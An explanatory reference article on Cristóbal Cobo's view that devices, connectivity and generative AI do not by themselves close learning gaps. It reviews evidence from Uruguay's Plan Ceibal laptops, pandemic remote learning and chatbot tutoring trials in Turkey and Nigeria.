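# Cristóbal Cobo on AI and the widening of digital and learning inequalities

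## What does Cobo mean by digital inequality?

Cristóbal Cobo is a Chilean researcher on education and technology. He argues that giving people devices, connections and now artificial intelligence (AI) does not by itself close the gaps between them, because people differ in what they can do with the tools. His argument is part of a longer debate about the digital divide, which is the difference between people or countries in their access to digital technology, their skills in using it, or what they gain from it. Cobo set out his version in a 2019 book, some years before chatbots reached schools.

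Cobo spent five years as an associate researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's centre for studying the internet, according to the OECD's speaker profile, *Cristobal Cobo*. From 2014 to 2019 he was founding director of the research centre at Uruguay's Ceibal Foundation, where he led research on Plan Ceibal, the programme that gives laptops and internet to pupils in public schools, according to WISE's *Dr. Cristóbal Cobo*. He therefore wrote about the limits of access while running the research arm of one of the best-known access programmes. He joined the World Bank in 2019 and is now a senior education specialist in its Europe and Central Asia team, working on AI in education and digital skills in middle- and low-income countries. He calls himself a critical enthusiast of technology.

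### Three layers of the digital divide

The oldest layer of digital inequality is access. Van Deursen and van Dijk recount that researchers and policy makers began to speak of a digital divide in the 1990s. At first they mostly meant differences in who had a computer and, once the internet had spread, who had a connection. They assumed that people with access benefit and people without it lose out. A government that sees the divide this way can measure it by counting computers and connections, and can expect to close it one day.

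Skills and use make up the second layer. Two people with the same laptop may differ in how well they search with it and what they use it for. Time spent online is a poor measure of either, and can make the divide appear reversed. *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2013) reports a representative survey of the Dutch population in which people with little education, and disabled people, used the internet for more hours of their spare time each day than highly educated and employed people did.

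The third layer is benefit. A person may know how to search job listings, do so every evening, and still not get a job. In *The third-level digital divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) used the title phrase to mean inequality in the tangible outcomes of internet use. They concluded that the internet remained more beneficial for people of higher social status, and that the difference lay in what those people achieved online, not in how extensively they used it. According to the London School of Economics press notice on the study (LSE, 2016), disabled people, the retired, the unemployed and carers benefited least overall. People in cities benefited more than people in the countryside. Helsper said in the notice that internet use "might exacerbate existing inequalities offline".

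In *Investigating Outcomes of Online Engagement*, van Deursen, van Dijk and Helsper used a single Dutch survey from 2013 to examine who benefits from being online. A single survey can show who is ahead at one moment but not whether the gap is growing. It also cannot easily separate the internet's effect from that of status, since a well-connected professional might have found a new job without going online. Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk (2017) reviewed the literature in *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes* and found no consistent terminology. Most of the determinants that researchers had identified concerned the second layer. Researchers had studied the third layer less, although it matters most for any claim about widening inequality.

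### How exclusion moves

Cobo reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. Chapter 1 of *Acepto las condiciones* ("I accept the terms"; Cobo, 2019) cites none of these studies and starts with older technologies. When radio, television and the fax were new, their first owners enjoyed a privilege that the people around them probably envied. As more households bought these devices, the first owners' prestige and power declined.

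According to Cobo, the first decades of the personal computer followed the same course. People spoke of the information-rich and the information-poor, and governments came to treat a device and a connection as the minimum for taking part in a knowledge society. This led to the "one-to-one" policies of the 2000s, such as one computer per child, which focused on the ratio of machines to people.

Then access spread in nearly every region, faster than almost anyone had predicted. Cobo still considers this first layer of inequality unresolved. About half the world was online in 2019, which, he remarks, also means that about half was not. He also cites research from developing countries in which women were almost 50% less likely to get online than men in the same communities. But even people on very low incomes could now often get a device and some kind of connection, and exclusion had shifted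 to other dimensions.

That wording slightly oversimplifies Cobo's own material. Later in the chapter he writes that long-marginalized groups (rural communities, disabled people, ethnic minorities and older people) remain on the margin while new asymmetries appear. On that reading, the new exclusions add to the old one rather than replace it. For example, he says a person over 50 or 60 who can't operate the technology and doesn't understand privacy risks or what an algorithm does is doubly or triply exposed.

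The broadest of the other dimensions is whether people, once connected, can extend their abilities, learn new ones, or create opportunities for themselves or their community. Researchers often call this meaningful use, as opposed to just having or operating a technology. Cobo adds that the skills in demand keep changing. At first, it was enough to be able to use office software and email. Later, it helped to be able to produce and share content on social networks and manage one's identity there. Cobo writes that these skills still matter but are no longer enough. If so, people who keep their skills but don't learn new ones can fall behind.

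For Cobo, digital inequality also includes differences in how well people judge sources. False news is old, but digital tools let its makers tailor a story to an individual reader's prejudices and fears. Everyone who uses the media is exposed to such stories, but not everyone can recognise and discard them. Cobo therefore sees two strata within the digital divide, separated by a cognitive difference more than a technical one.

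The last dimension is understanding the algorithms, the automated rules by which a service selects what each user sees. Cobo says that most people who accept a service's default settings are "choosing not to choose", a phrase he borrows from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They save themselves the effort of deciding and hand part of their autonomy to someone else. The book's title refers to the same habit. Hardly anyone reads the terms of service of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, which Cobo found add up to more than 45,000 words, about half the length of Orwell's *1984*.

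AI gets only a few lines in the chapter. Cobo thought it remained to be seen whether AI would bring new capabilities into the world of work. If it did, he could easily imagine new gaps between people who could adapt and people left dependent or marginal. This 2019 conjecture concerned jobs, not classrooms. He had already addressed classroom technology in *Reseña* (Cobo Romaní, 2017, signed with both surnames), a review of a Uruguayan collection of studies on digital technology and society. There he endorsed the editors' position that a device itself has no effect on learning, and that the effect comes from the setting in which a school places it and the interactions around it.

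### Scribes and vassals

Cobo compares the new order to the Middle Ages, when a few monks could write books, some other people could read them, and everyone else had to listen while someone read aloud. Printing changed this, but it took several centuries before a large part of humanity could read. His "digital scribes" are the people who write code, regulate, or produce and broker digital content and services. His "data vassals" hand over their personal data, knowingly or not, in return for services that look free, and others process and sell that data.

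In this comparison, a person who uses dozens of apps all day is like the villager who listens to a lot of reading, not the scribe. Cobo makes the same point about people with a YouTube channel and thousands of followers, who may believe they are leading when they are closer to being the product on sale. He therefore warns that access, a connection and basic digital skills do not amount to a privileged position.

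The vivid image of scribes and vassals conflates the inequality between technology companies and nearly all of their users with the inequality among those users. A rich pupil who has a private tutor but has never seen a line of code is as much a data vassal as a poor pupil in a crowded school. Cobo more or less concedes this when he writes that "smartphone zombies", his term for people who live in the service of their phones, come from every social class. The image therefore explains dependence on platforms but offers very little explanation of why one learner does better than another. The useful part of the chapter for that question is its plainer argument about skills and judgement.

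Critical digital literacy is Cobo's main educational answer to both problems. In the book's glossary he defines it as the ability to understand digital media critically and broadly, including their social, economic and political implications. In practice, this means judging digital information and understanding how platforms and algorithms shape what people see and do. A person who has it should be able to question claims that a technology is neutral, ask who gains power from it, and look for another course of action. The glossary entry also includes not rushing to judgement and recognising the limits of what one can claim.

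Cobo wants transparency from digital services as well as education for their users, but he does not expect every citizen to become a computer scientist. Drivers can find out how much a car pollutes without knowing automotive engineering, because the authorities set codes and give guidance. Digital services lacked anything comparable. He thinks individuals have little chance of protecting their data alone, and he compares a user who takes on a large telecommunications company to David facing Goliath.

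Cobo asks which of these abilities will be hardest to teach on a large scale, but he leaves open how well schools can teach them. He doesn't discuss in the chapter the further difficulty that well-staffed schools could probably teach critical digital literacy sooner and better than struggling ones. The remedy would then follow the same pattern of inequality as the problem.

### What the reviewers made of it

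Academic reviewers received the book warmly and raised almost no objections. Gallardo-Echenique (2019), in *Brechas y asimetrías que emergen en la era digital*, called it meticulously justified and recommended it to readers in Latin American and Iberian education. Josserme (2020) titled the review *Comentario crítico de Cobo, C. (2019)* ("critical comment"), but retold the argument with approval and stressed that political decisions and regulation have to accompany the education of citizens. Neither reviewer disputed the claim that exclusion moves from access to other dimensions.

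The praise "meticulously justified" is fair for some of the chapter. On phones and attention, Cobo describes an experiment with almost 800 people, who did worse on mathematics and memory tasks when their phone lay face down on the desk than when it was in another room. He also warns that the link between heavy phone use and anxiety or depression in minors is a correlation. The praise fits his main claim less well. In the few pages where he moves from access to skills, sources and algorithms, he argues from analogy and plausibility, and gives two references: an introduction to the history of the book and a newspaper interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

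The Dutch research supports Cobo's points that heavy use is not the same as advantage and that people of higher social status tend to benefit more. It gives much less support to the idea that understanding algorithms is what now separates the included from the excluded. The chapter has no evidence that people who understand algorithms learn more or earn more than people who don't.

### When does a gap widen?

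Cobo writes of gaps that open, shift and change form, but he offers no way of telling whether a given gap has grown. The test that follows is this reference's own illustration, not Cobo's formula. It treats a group's average gain from a tool as a product:

average gain = share of the group who use the tool × mean gain among users

In a hypothetical example, a tool raises test scores in two groups of pupils. In the advantaged group, 90% use it and gain an average of 10 points. In the disadvantaged group, 50% use it and gain an average of 4. The first row of the table shows the result for these figures. The other two rows show what happens if a government equalises the share of users, or if it somehow equalises the average gain per user.

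| Case | Advantaged group gains | Disadvantaged group gains | Gap grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal use, unequal benefit | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 7 |
| Equal use (90%), unequal benefit | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Unequal use, equal benefit (10 points) | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 |

With these numbers, equal access removes less than a quarter of the widening. This illustrates Cobo's point, though the numbers are invented and others would give a different result. If users in both groups gained the same amount, closing the access gap would stop the widening altogether.

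Everyone gains in all three cases. If the groups had started at 60 and 40 points, the first case would take them to 69 and 42, widening the gap from 20 points to 27. Whether that is a bad result depends on what the scores are for. A poor pupil who can now read a contract is better off, whatever happened in the richer school. But if universities award places by rank, the same pupil's chances of getting one have fallen.

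A tool can also narrow the gap by harming learning. Suppose it does pupils' work for them, and users in both groups lose 5 points. The advantaged group's average falls by 4.5 points and the disadvantaged group's by 2.5, because more of the advantaged pupils use the tool. The gap narrows by 2 points, though both groups do worse.

The formula assumes that non-users neither gain nor lose, and that newcomers to a tool gain as much as the people already using it. Newcomers may well gain less if they have weaker skills or less help at home. The formula also requires four numbers, and a single study seldom supplies them all. A survey of who uses chatbots provides only the two shares. A trial that reports one average effect for all its pupils measures benefit, but doesn't show which group gained more.

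## What did Uruguay's laptops and pandemic remote learning show?

Uruguay is an unusually good test of the claim that access is not enough. Its government gave every public primary school pupil a laptop within about two years, so researchers could check whether pupils who had one for longer learned more. School closures during COVID-19 provided a second, messier test in many countries at once. Both tests came before generative AI reached schools.

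### A laptop for every pupil

Plan Ceibal began in 2007 in partnership with One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that Nicholas Negroponte of MIT founded to supply cheap, rugged laptops to children in developing countries. Yanguas (2018) recounts in *Technology and Educational Choices* that laptops reached one province at the end of 2007, sixteen more in 2008, and Canelones and the capital, Montevideo, in 2009. Middle schools followed between 2009 and 2011. Pupils took the laptops home and could keep them when they finished primary school. The programme also installed wireless internet in public schools. It had cost about $500 million by 2017, and Yanguas puts the final cost at roughly $600 per pupil.

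*The Impact of a Mathematics Computer-Assisted Learning Platform* (Perera and Aboal, 2019) gives Plan Ceibal's own figures for the poorest and richest tenths of households. The last column is the difference between them.

| Households with | Poorest tenth | Richest tenth | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer, 2007 | 6% | 73% | 67 |
| A computer, 2014 | 75% | 90% | 15 |
| Internet, 2007 | 1% | 63% | 62 |
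| Internet, 2014 | 27% | 90% | 63 |

Perera and Aboal write that the gaps in computer and home internet access both fell abruptly. The computer gap clearly did. The home internet gap did not fall in percentage points, although the richest tenth went from being 63 times as likely as the poorest to have a connection to about three times as likely. Ceibal provided internet in schools and some public places, so in 2014 most of the poorest households still had no connection at home.

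Ceibal seems to have caused most of the narrowing in computer ownership, although computers were getting cheaper everywhere in those years. Yanguas tracked home computers using Uruguay's monthly household survey. Among children aged 6 to 15, the share with a computer at home rose from 50% to 75% in the quarter when laptops arrived in their province, and reached 90% in the next quarter. The share did not change at that time among adults living without children or among pupils in private schools, who got no laptops.

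### Did pupils learn more?

The main evaluation of test scores is by de Melo, Machado and Miranda (2017), in *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño*. An English version, *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, describes the design. About 2,080 pupils in 90 public schools took mathematics and reading tests in October 2006, in third grade, and again in October 2009, when most were in sixth. By the second test, some had owned a laptop for almost two years and others for less than a month. The researchers used each child's exact delivery date to test whether scores had risen more for pupils who had been using the laptop longer.

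Uruguay's laptops had no statistically significant effect on mathematics or reading scores once the researchers allowed for differences between Montevideo and the rest of the country. Montevideo got its laptops last, and its schools were already changing differently from those elsewhere. The adjusted estimates were 0.04 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out test scores are) per year with the laptop in mathematics and -0.07 SD in reading. The simplest comparison, without this adjustment, had shown a gain of 0.16 SD per year in mathematics. The researchers also found no significant difference in effect by the mother's education.

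The standard errors are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.15 SD to a gain of about 0.23 SD per year in mathematics, so "no effect" is a little too strong a reading. The estimates by mother's education are even less precise. In addition, 65% of the pupils' households had another computer, so for many children the comparison was between one computer and two.

Survey data from the same researchers suggest why scores hardly moved. Pupils mostly used the laptops in class to look things up online, and many schools did not use them every day. Teacher training was optional. Principals at 83% of schools said fewer than half their pupils could connect at the same time. Yet 86% of principals thought the programme had improved learning. They may have seen benefits that reading and mathematics tests miss, but their impressions did not match the scores.

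Yanguas looked for later effects by comparing people aged about 19 who had been young enough to get a laptop with slightly older people from the same province who had just missed out. The comparison adjusted for each province's existing trend. The programme added an estimated 0.07 years of schooling, or about three weeks. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.23 years to a gain of 0.35, which allows for a gain of four months but not half a year. Yanguas found no significant effect for people from households either above or below the median income. These young people got their laptops late in primary school or in middle school, so the result may not hold for children who have a device from the age of six.

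Some outcomes other than years of schooling did change. Teenage pregnancy fell among those exposed to the programme. Those who went on to the public university were less likely to enrol in several degrees at once and more likely to choose health subjects, which have good job prospects. Yanguas suggests that these students were better informed. If so, the benefit went to a minority, since only 18% of people aged 18 to 20 had enrolled in any university.

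Uruguay's experience supports Cobo's central claim well. The country came close to equalising computer ownership, but neither evaluation could detect more learning or more schooling. The evidence gives much less support to the stronger idea that advantaged children get more out of the same device. Whether a gap widens depends on use multiplied by benefit, and the benefit seems to have been close to zero for everyone, so the laptops probably left the gap unchanged.

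### What pupils did with the devices

While Cobo directed the Ceibal Foundation's research centre, he helped to study whether a new device makes pupils more active online. Ceibal replaces pupils' devices every few years and delivers them to different schools on different dates. Because these dates were unrelated to how active the pupils had been, Aguerrebere, Cobo and Whitehill (2018), in *Estimating the Treatment Effect of New Device Deployment*, compared sixth-graders who had just received a device with those still waiting for one.

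In 2015, pupils' activity on Ceibal's online classroom platform was 114% higher in the month after delivery than it would otherwise have been, and in 2016 it was 49% higher. The increase was small in absolute terms, at about ten extra actions, and the median pupil performed just seven actions a month on the platform. Pupils also attempted 87% more exercises on the mathematics platform in the first month, but no significant effect remained in the second or third. The researchers found no improvement in accuracy, though they had no comparison group for that question.

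These findings cover only active users. The researchers excluded pupils who had opened the classroom platform on fewer than ten days in the year, which removed 45% of sixth-graders from the 2015 data and 35% from the 2016 data. They also gave no results by family income, so the study cannot show whether new devices helped poorer pupils catch up in platform use.

Aguerrebere and colleagues concluded from the low activity that teachers might need better training in using online resources. But their main result shows that access still mattered in Uruguay, which had supposedly solved that problem. They suspected that many pupils became more active because their new device replaced a broken one. A government that counts the laptops it has handed out will overestimate how many children have one that works.

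The most encouraging result from Uruguay comes from an online mathematics platform that Ceibal has offered schools since 2013. The platform, made by the German company bettermarks, adjusts exercises to each pupil's level and explains mistakes immediately. Perera and Aboal followed 2,143 pupils in 237 public and private schools who took tests in 2013 and again in 2016. Those who used the platform gained about 0.2 SD more in mathematics than those who didn't. For comparison, the average pupil gained 2.6 SD over the three years.

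Perera and Aboal found that the effect grew as pupils' socioeconomic status fell. Richer pupils were also less likely to use the platform, because private schools took it up less. For both reasons, the platform should have narrowed the gap between rich and poor pupils. This is evidence against a general rule that digital tools favour the better-off, but it fits Cobo's view that the effect depends on how a school uses the technology. Similarly, the Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* summarises earlier research showing that when technology has raised results in developing countries, the gains have often come from structured programmes, such as after-school sessions with extra teaching time and guidance.

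Teachers decided whether to use the platform, so the 0.2 SD may partly reflect differences between pupils or teachers. Perera and Aboal cleverly adjusted for each pupil's progress in reading, because keen pupils and good all-round teachers should improve results in both subjects, while the platform should improve only mathematics. As they acknowledge, this doesn't account for teachers who are especially good at mathematics and also like the platform. Pupils who did no more than 20 exercises in 2016 still had an advantage of 0.19 SD, almost the average for all users. Some had used the platform in earlier years, but that's a lot of progress for so little practice, so part of the effect is probably due to the teachers.

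### Who took part when schools closed

In April 2020 about 1.6 billion pupils were out of school. Cobo, by then at the World Bank, co-wrote two reports on what governments offered them instead.

In *Remote learning during the global school lockdown*, Barron Rodriguez, Cobo and colleagues (2021) studied 17 countries. They looked closely at Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and Sierra Leone, and then at 13 countries, including Kenya again. Most of the 13 were poor, and Estonia and Uruguay were the two rich ones. The researchers drew on more than 130 interviews, held mainly between May and November 2020, with people such as education officials, union officers and heads of non-governmental organisations. They examined how effective these experts thought remote learning was, defining effectiveness broadly to include wide coverage, engaged pupils and low costs as well as learning.

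Such interviews can show what governments tried and what went wrong, but not whether children learned anything. Some of the people interviewed were also judging their own programmes. Earlier, in Uruguay, principals' favourable impressions of the laptops had not matched test scores.

The second report, *Remote Learning during COVID-19* (Muñoz-Najar, Gilberto and colleagues, 2021), has better evidence on both use and learning. Cobo was one of its six authors. It covers March 2020 to October 2021 and combines the earlier interviews with a survey of education ministries, telephone surveys of households and other researchers' studies of test scores.

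In the telephone surveys, take-up, the share of people offered a service who use it, ranged from 100% in Bulgaria to 20% in Ethiopia and the Philippines, with Burkina Faso at 52%. The surveys counted any learning activity, whether a radio lesson or an assignment from a teacher, so these figures are generous. Within countries, take-up rose with parents' education. In several countries, including Peru and the Philippines, children in households where no adult had been to school were three to four times less likely to take part than children of university-educated parents.

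Some of this was due to a lack of access. Fewer than 32% of people in Haiti used the internet, yet the government's main offer was an online platform for pupils facing national examinations. Muñoz-Najar and colleagues use the term "remote learning paradox" for governments putting lessons online when most of their pupils could not get online. Nearly 40% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had offered no remote learning by June 2021. Cobo's remark that exclusion has shifted away from access does not describe these places well.

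Elsewhere, families had the device but did not take part. In Edo, a Nigerian state that taught through mobile phones, 91% of households had one, but only 29% of primary pupils had used the interactive platform by mid-July 2020. Officials said this was because parents needed their phones for work and siblings had to share. Among poorer pupils in Bangladesh, 86% knew about the government's television lessons, but 43% had watched them in the past week. Children with the equipment also needed adults who had time to help and felt able to. In the Netherlands, 75% of parents with a graduate degree felt capable of helping with secondary schoolwork, compared with 40% of less educated parents.

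Peru did better by not relying on the internet, which only 24% of its households had. Its ministry broadcast lessons on television and on more than 1,100 local radio stations, in nine indigenous languages, and asked teachers to keep in touch by phone and WhatsApp. The programme reached almost 85% of pupils, but not equally, as Peru was also one of the countries with a steep difference by parents' education.

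### What pupils learned at home

Measured learning was mostly worse than in ordinary years. In the Netherlands, after eight weeks of school closure, pupils were about a fifth of a school year behind earlier year groups. The losses were up to 60% larger among children of less educated parents. In Flemish Belgium, sixth-graders scored 0.19 SD lower in mathematics and 0.29 SD lower in language than previous cohorts, and inequality rose both within and between schools. Losses in Germany were smaller, at under 0.1 SD, but weaker pupils again lost more. In Switzerland, secondary pupils learned at their usual pace, while primary pupils learned about half as fast as they did in class.

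The Dutch result is the best pandemic evidence for Cobo's argument. Muñoz-Najar and colleagues describe the country's remote learning as technologically advanced, yet the less advantaged children still lost more. But the studies compare remote learning with ordinary school, not with closed schools and no remote learning, so they can't show whether the technology widened the gap or kept it from widening further. Children who spend eight weeks at home with less educated parents might well fall further behind without any screens.

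A trial in Nepal comes closer to isolating the effect of remote teaching. Researchers randomly selected some of 3,700 households with children in public school and offered them tutoring by phone call and text message, which raised basic numeracy by 30%. The tutoring relied on old, cheap technology and a human teacher.

Both World Bank reports recommend choosing technology that suits what families have, and giving teachers lasting training and support. Barron Rodriguez and colleagues also recommend a trimmed curriculum, continuous monitoring and national plans for catching up. Muñoz-Najar and colleagues add regular two-way contact between teachers and pupils, support for parents, and cooperation across government and with private partners. The differences in take-up are good evidence for the advice on technology, and the Nepalese trial is some evidence for two-way contact. The evidence for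 training is weaker. In the ministry survey, 73% of countries reported giving teachers special training for remote instruction, but Muñoz-Najar and colleagues found no hard evidence that such programmes worked.

### Uruguay's head start

When Uruguay closed its schools in March 2020, pupils already had devices, teachers had used the online platforms for years, and Ceibal launched a home-learning programme at once. Telecommunications companies stopped charging for data used on the main education sites. An average of 206,000 people a day used the classroom platform until the end of June, and 96% of primary pupils took online assessments while schools were closed. Muñoz-Najar and colleagues also report that use of Ceibal's platforms was 2,454% higher in March 2020 than a year earlier, but this overstates the achievement because the school year starts in March and use had been low.

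Uruguay was also one of the few places where scores held up. A national assessment of third- and sixth-graders found no relevant difference in scores between 2017 and 2020. Pupils who made more use of platforms that let them interact with their teachers did better, even after accounting for their social background.

Ceibal made it possible to offer online lessons to nearly everyone, which most countries in the region could not do, but it may not be the reason scores held steady. Every public school had Ceibal, so there is no similar group of Uruguayan pupils who went through the closures without it. Uruguay had also begun to reopen its schools by the middle of 2020, which may explain the steady scores just as well. Australia's average scores also held steady. The link between platform use and results may only mean that keener pupils and better-organised teachers used the platforms more.

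In their account of Uruguay, Muñoz-Najar and colleagues state that the mathematics platform raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but they omit the cautions that Perera and Aboal attached to this result. They also do not mention there that researchers had found no effect from the laptops themselves, although Cobo had cited that finding in the 2018 device study.

An average can also stay steady while gaps between pupils grow. In a publication from their joint project Digital Bridges for Educational Equity, UNICEF and Ceibal report that pupils' participation differed markedly during the pandemic, with some gaps widening and new ones appearing. They set up the project more than a decade after the first laptops arrived, to find out what kept pupils, especially the most vulnerable, from using Ceibal's platforms.

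## How could AI widen learning gaps between students in one country?

In 2019 Cobo worried about AI's effect on jobs. By 2026 he was also worried about its effect on students. In the World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia* (2026), he, Rita Almeida and Alberto Munoz-Najar argue that AI "is not skill-neutral". They say that students who can use it critically and responsibly benefit, while the others risk falling further behind. They focus mainly on generative AI, such as chatbots, which produces text, images or other content on request. Their claim goes further than Cobo's older point that devices alone don't help. Uruguay's laptops probably left the gap unchanged, but a tool that mostly helps strong students would widen it.

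### Why the same chatbot might help one student more

Suppose two students ask a chatbot to solve the same equation. One has good foundational skills (reading, mathematics and basic reasoning), so she can follow each step and ask about any that look odd. The other can't follow the steps and copies the answer. Both hand in correct homework, but only the first has learned anything. Cobo and his co-authors call the second student's experience "an illusion of learning". They cite forthcoming work by Oakley and colleagues for the claim that students with strong cognitive skills use AI more effectively.

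Knowing how they learn also helps students use AI well. At a World Bank workshop in Vienna in June 2025, a teenager called Aleksandra said she easily remembered details from novels, so she used AI to turn her schoolwork into a story. This costs nothing, but a student has to know her own memory well enough to think of it.

Saavedra and Barron divide students into AI-empowered, AI-dependent and AI-excluded groups. Aleksandra would presumably count as empowered, the student who copies as dependent, and a student with no usable connection as excluded. The labels are useful, though the same student could be empowered in history and dependent in mathematics.

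AI could also narrow these gaps. A struggling student may gain the most from a patient explanation at ten in the evening, especially if richer classmates already have private tutors. We can't tell from reasoning alone which effect is larger.

Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar think that whether AI widens learning gaps depends largely on teachers. Students have to think if a teacher asks them to find the mistake in a chatbot's essay, but if the homework is an ordinary essay, they may have a chatbot write it. Examinations also matter because they influence what schools spend time on. According to the World Bank post, national examinations in Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye rarely test critical thinking or the ability to judge information, so schools have little reason to teach students to question a chatbot's answers.

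### What the readiness studies measured

The post draws on World Bank assessments of AI readiness in these three countries. AI readiness is an education system's capacity to use AI well, and it covers policy, infrastructure, staff and curriculum. Cobo co-wrote the Romanian and Bulgarian studies.

The new evidence in *Artificial Intelligence in Romania's Pre University Education* (Chiran, Sava and Cobo, 2026) comes from 21 interviews in January and February 2026. Seven were with private companies that supply AI or other educational technology, seven with non-governmental organisations, five with officials, one with the national AI research hub and one with the head of a rural school. The researchers interviewed no students or classroom teachers, which they acknowledge is an important limitation.

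The study's figures on equipment and skills come from existing surveys. Over a third of Roma households have no computer or tablet for regular use, and often the only device is a smartphone. Internet access is 83% in rural areas and 95% in urban ones. Rural schools are also more likely to report slow or unstable connections, so a whole class often can't use an online tool at once. Much of this doesn't show in the national average. Across Romania, 26% of students attend schools whose principals report a lack of digital resources, only slightly above the OECD average of 24%.

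Skills are a larger problem. Nearly half of Romanian eighth-graders fell below the basic level in an international test of computer and information literacy in 2023. In PISA 2022, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, 51% of Romanian students reached the basic level in mathematics, compared with 69% across the OECD. Students in advantaged schools scored 80 to 100 points higher in reading than those in disadvantaged schools, which Chiran and colleagues equate to more than two years of schooling. If Cobo is right about foundational skills, stronger and weaker students will get very different results from the same chatbot. But the reading gap predates ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused it.

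Chiran and colleagues place Romania at "Emergent", the third of four stages of readiness. They define an emergent country as one that has a coherent national strategy for AI in education with dedicated funding, but they report that Romania has no such strategy. The stage below, with partial guidelines and uneven connections, seems a better fit.

For *Изкуствен интелект в българското училищно образование* ("Artificial intelligence in Bulgarian school education"), Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar and colleagues (2025) interviewed education experts and senior policy makers between April and June 2025 and reviewed existing data and literature. By 2022, Bulgaria had more devices per student than the OECD average. Yet 62% of rural principals said that poor internet access hindered learning, compared with 29% of urban principals. Tenth-graders in a 2022 national study struggled to interpret online information,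 especially when a task required critical thinking. Like Cobo, Spasova and colleagues conclude that access to devices doesn't by itself produce skills.

They also cite a survey of 1,463 Bulgarian teachers, in which over 70% knew of AI tools and about half had tried them in their work. A later industry survey for the education ministry covered 10,038 students, as well as 1,767 teachers and 210 school leaders, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools' Readiness for AI* (2026).

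The World Bank post reports that Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through its online teacher network and provides an AI assistant for students. The post doesn't explain how the Turkish assessment gathered its evidence. The number trained is also a poor guide to what happens in class. Only 23.8% of Turkish teachers said they had used AI in the past year, against an OECD average of 36.3%, according to the Turkish organisation İLKE.

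All these figures describe unequal conditions. To show that AI widens gaps in learning, researchers would have to compare the progress of stronger and weaker students with and without it, and neither the Romanian nor the Bulgarian study attempted this. Cobo and his co-authors write that AI "tends to amplify existing inequalities in skills", as though they had observed it across the three countries, but this evidence supports the claim only as a reasonable prediction.

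One of their success stories illustrates the danger they warn of. They report that SARO, a Romanian study assistant that works through WhatsApp, raised homework completion by 28%, but students may have finished more homework without learning more.

### When better homework meant worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in *PNAS*, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems without a computer.

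Classes differed only in the practice period. Some had textbooks and notes, while others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a version that gave hints instead of the answer, using correct solutions and a list of common mistakes supplied by teachers. The table shows average marks out of 100. The mark for each chatbot group is the average for classes without AI plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

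| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The version with hints more than doubled practice marks and made no detectable difference to exam marks, so the safeguards prevented the harm without measurably improving learning.

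Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students using the chatbot as a crutch. Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. Chatbots have since become far better at school mathematics, which makes spotting wrong answers a less valuable skill but probably makes copying more tempting.

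Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those with the hints thought they had done better in the exam, though they hadn't. This is good evidence for the illusion of learning. It also makes it less likely that an exam without AI will be enough to discourage copying, since students who don't notice the problem have no reason to change their habits before the exam.

The trial gives much less support to the claim about inequality. Both chatbots reduced the spread of marks during practice, apparently because they helped the weakest students most. Practice marks alone would have suggested that the gap was closing, but in the exam the spread did not differ significantly from that in classes without AI. When the researchers compared groups of students they had specified in advance, they found little or no sign of differences. The ordinary chatbot harmed learning on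 average, but it didn't clearly harm weaker students more.

The OECD has since warned that AI can improve students' grades without producing lasting learning. Atagün reports in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* that the OECD illustrates this with a field study of around 1,000 Turkish high-school students. This appears to be the same trial, so the warning should not count as a second result.

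### Who gained from AI tutoring?

AI raised test scores in Nigeria, but stronger students gained more. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues evaluated a World Bank after-school programme that ran in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The researchers chose participants by lottery from volunteers. The students, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions in their school's computer lab. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied opening prompts that made the chatbot act as a tutor, and walked round to keep students on task.

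Students who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final pencil-and-paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 SD higher on the English part alone. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

Students at every level gained, but those who already had better marks gained more, as did those from better-off homes. De Simone and colleagues suggest that many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Students with better marks also attended more sessions. The programme therefore seems to have widened the gap while still helping weaker students.

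Girls were the exception, because they started behind the boys but gained 0.42 SD more. De Simone and colleagues advise caution, since one low-scoring girls-only school seems to have influenced the result.

The trial has other weaknesses. The control group had no extra sessions, so the gain may come partly from up to 18 additional hours of supervised English. Only 64% of students offered a place and 50% of the control group took the final test. The overall effect stayed positive after the researchers corrected for this, but the comparisons between richer and poorer students are more fragile. Leaving out the largest school, which had a third of the sample, halves the overall effect to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to reduced statistical power, which makes an estimate less certain but doesn't explain why it is so much lower. The World Bank was also judging its own programme,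 and the team thanks Cobo for supporting it.

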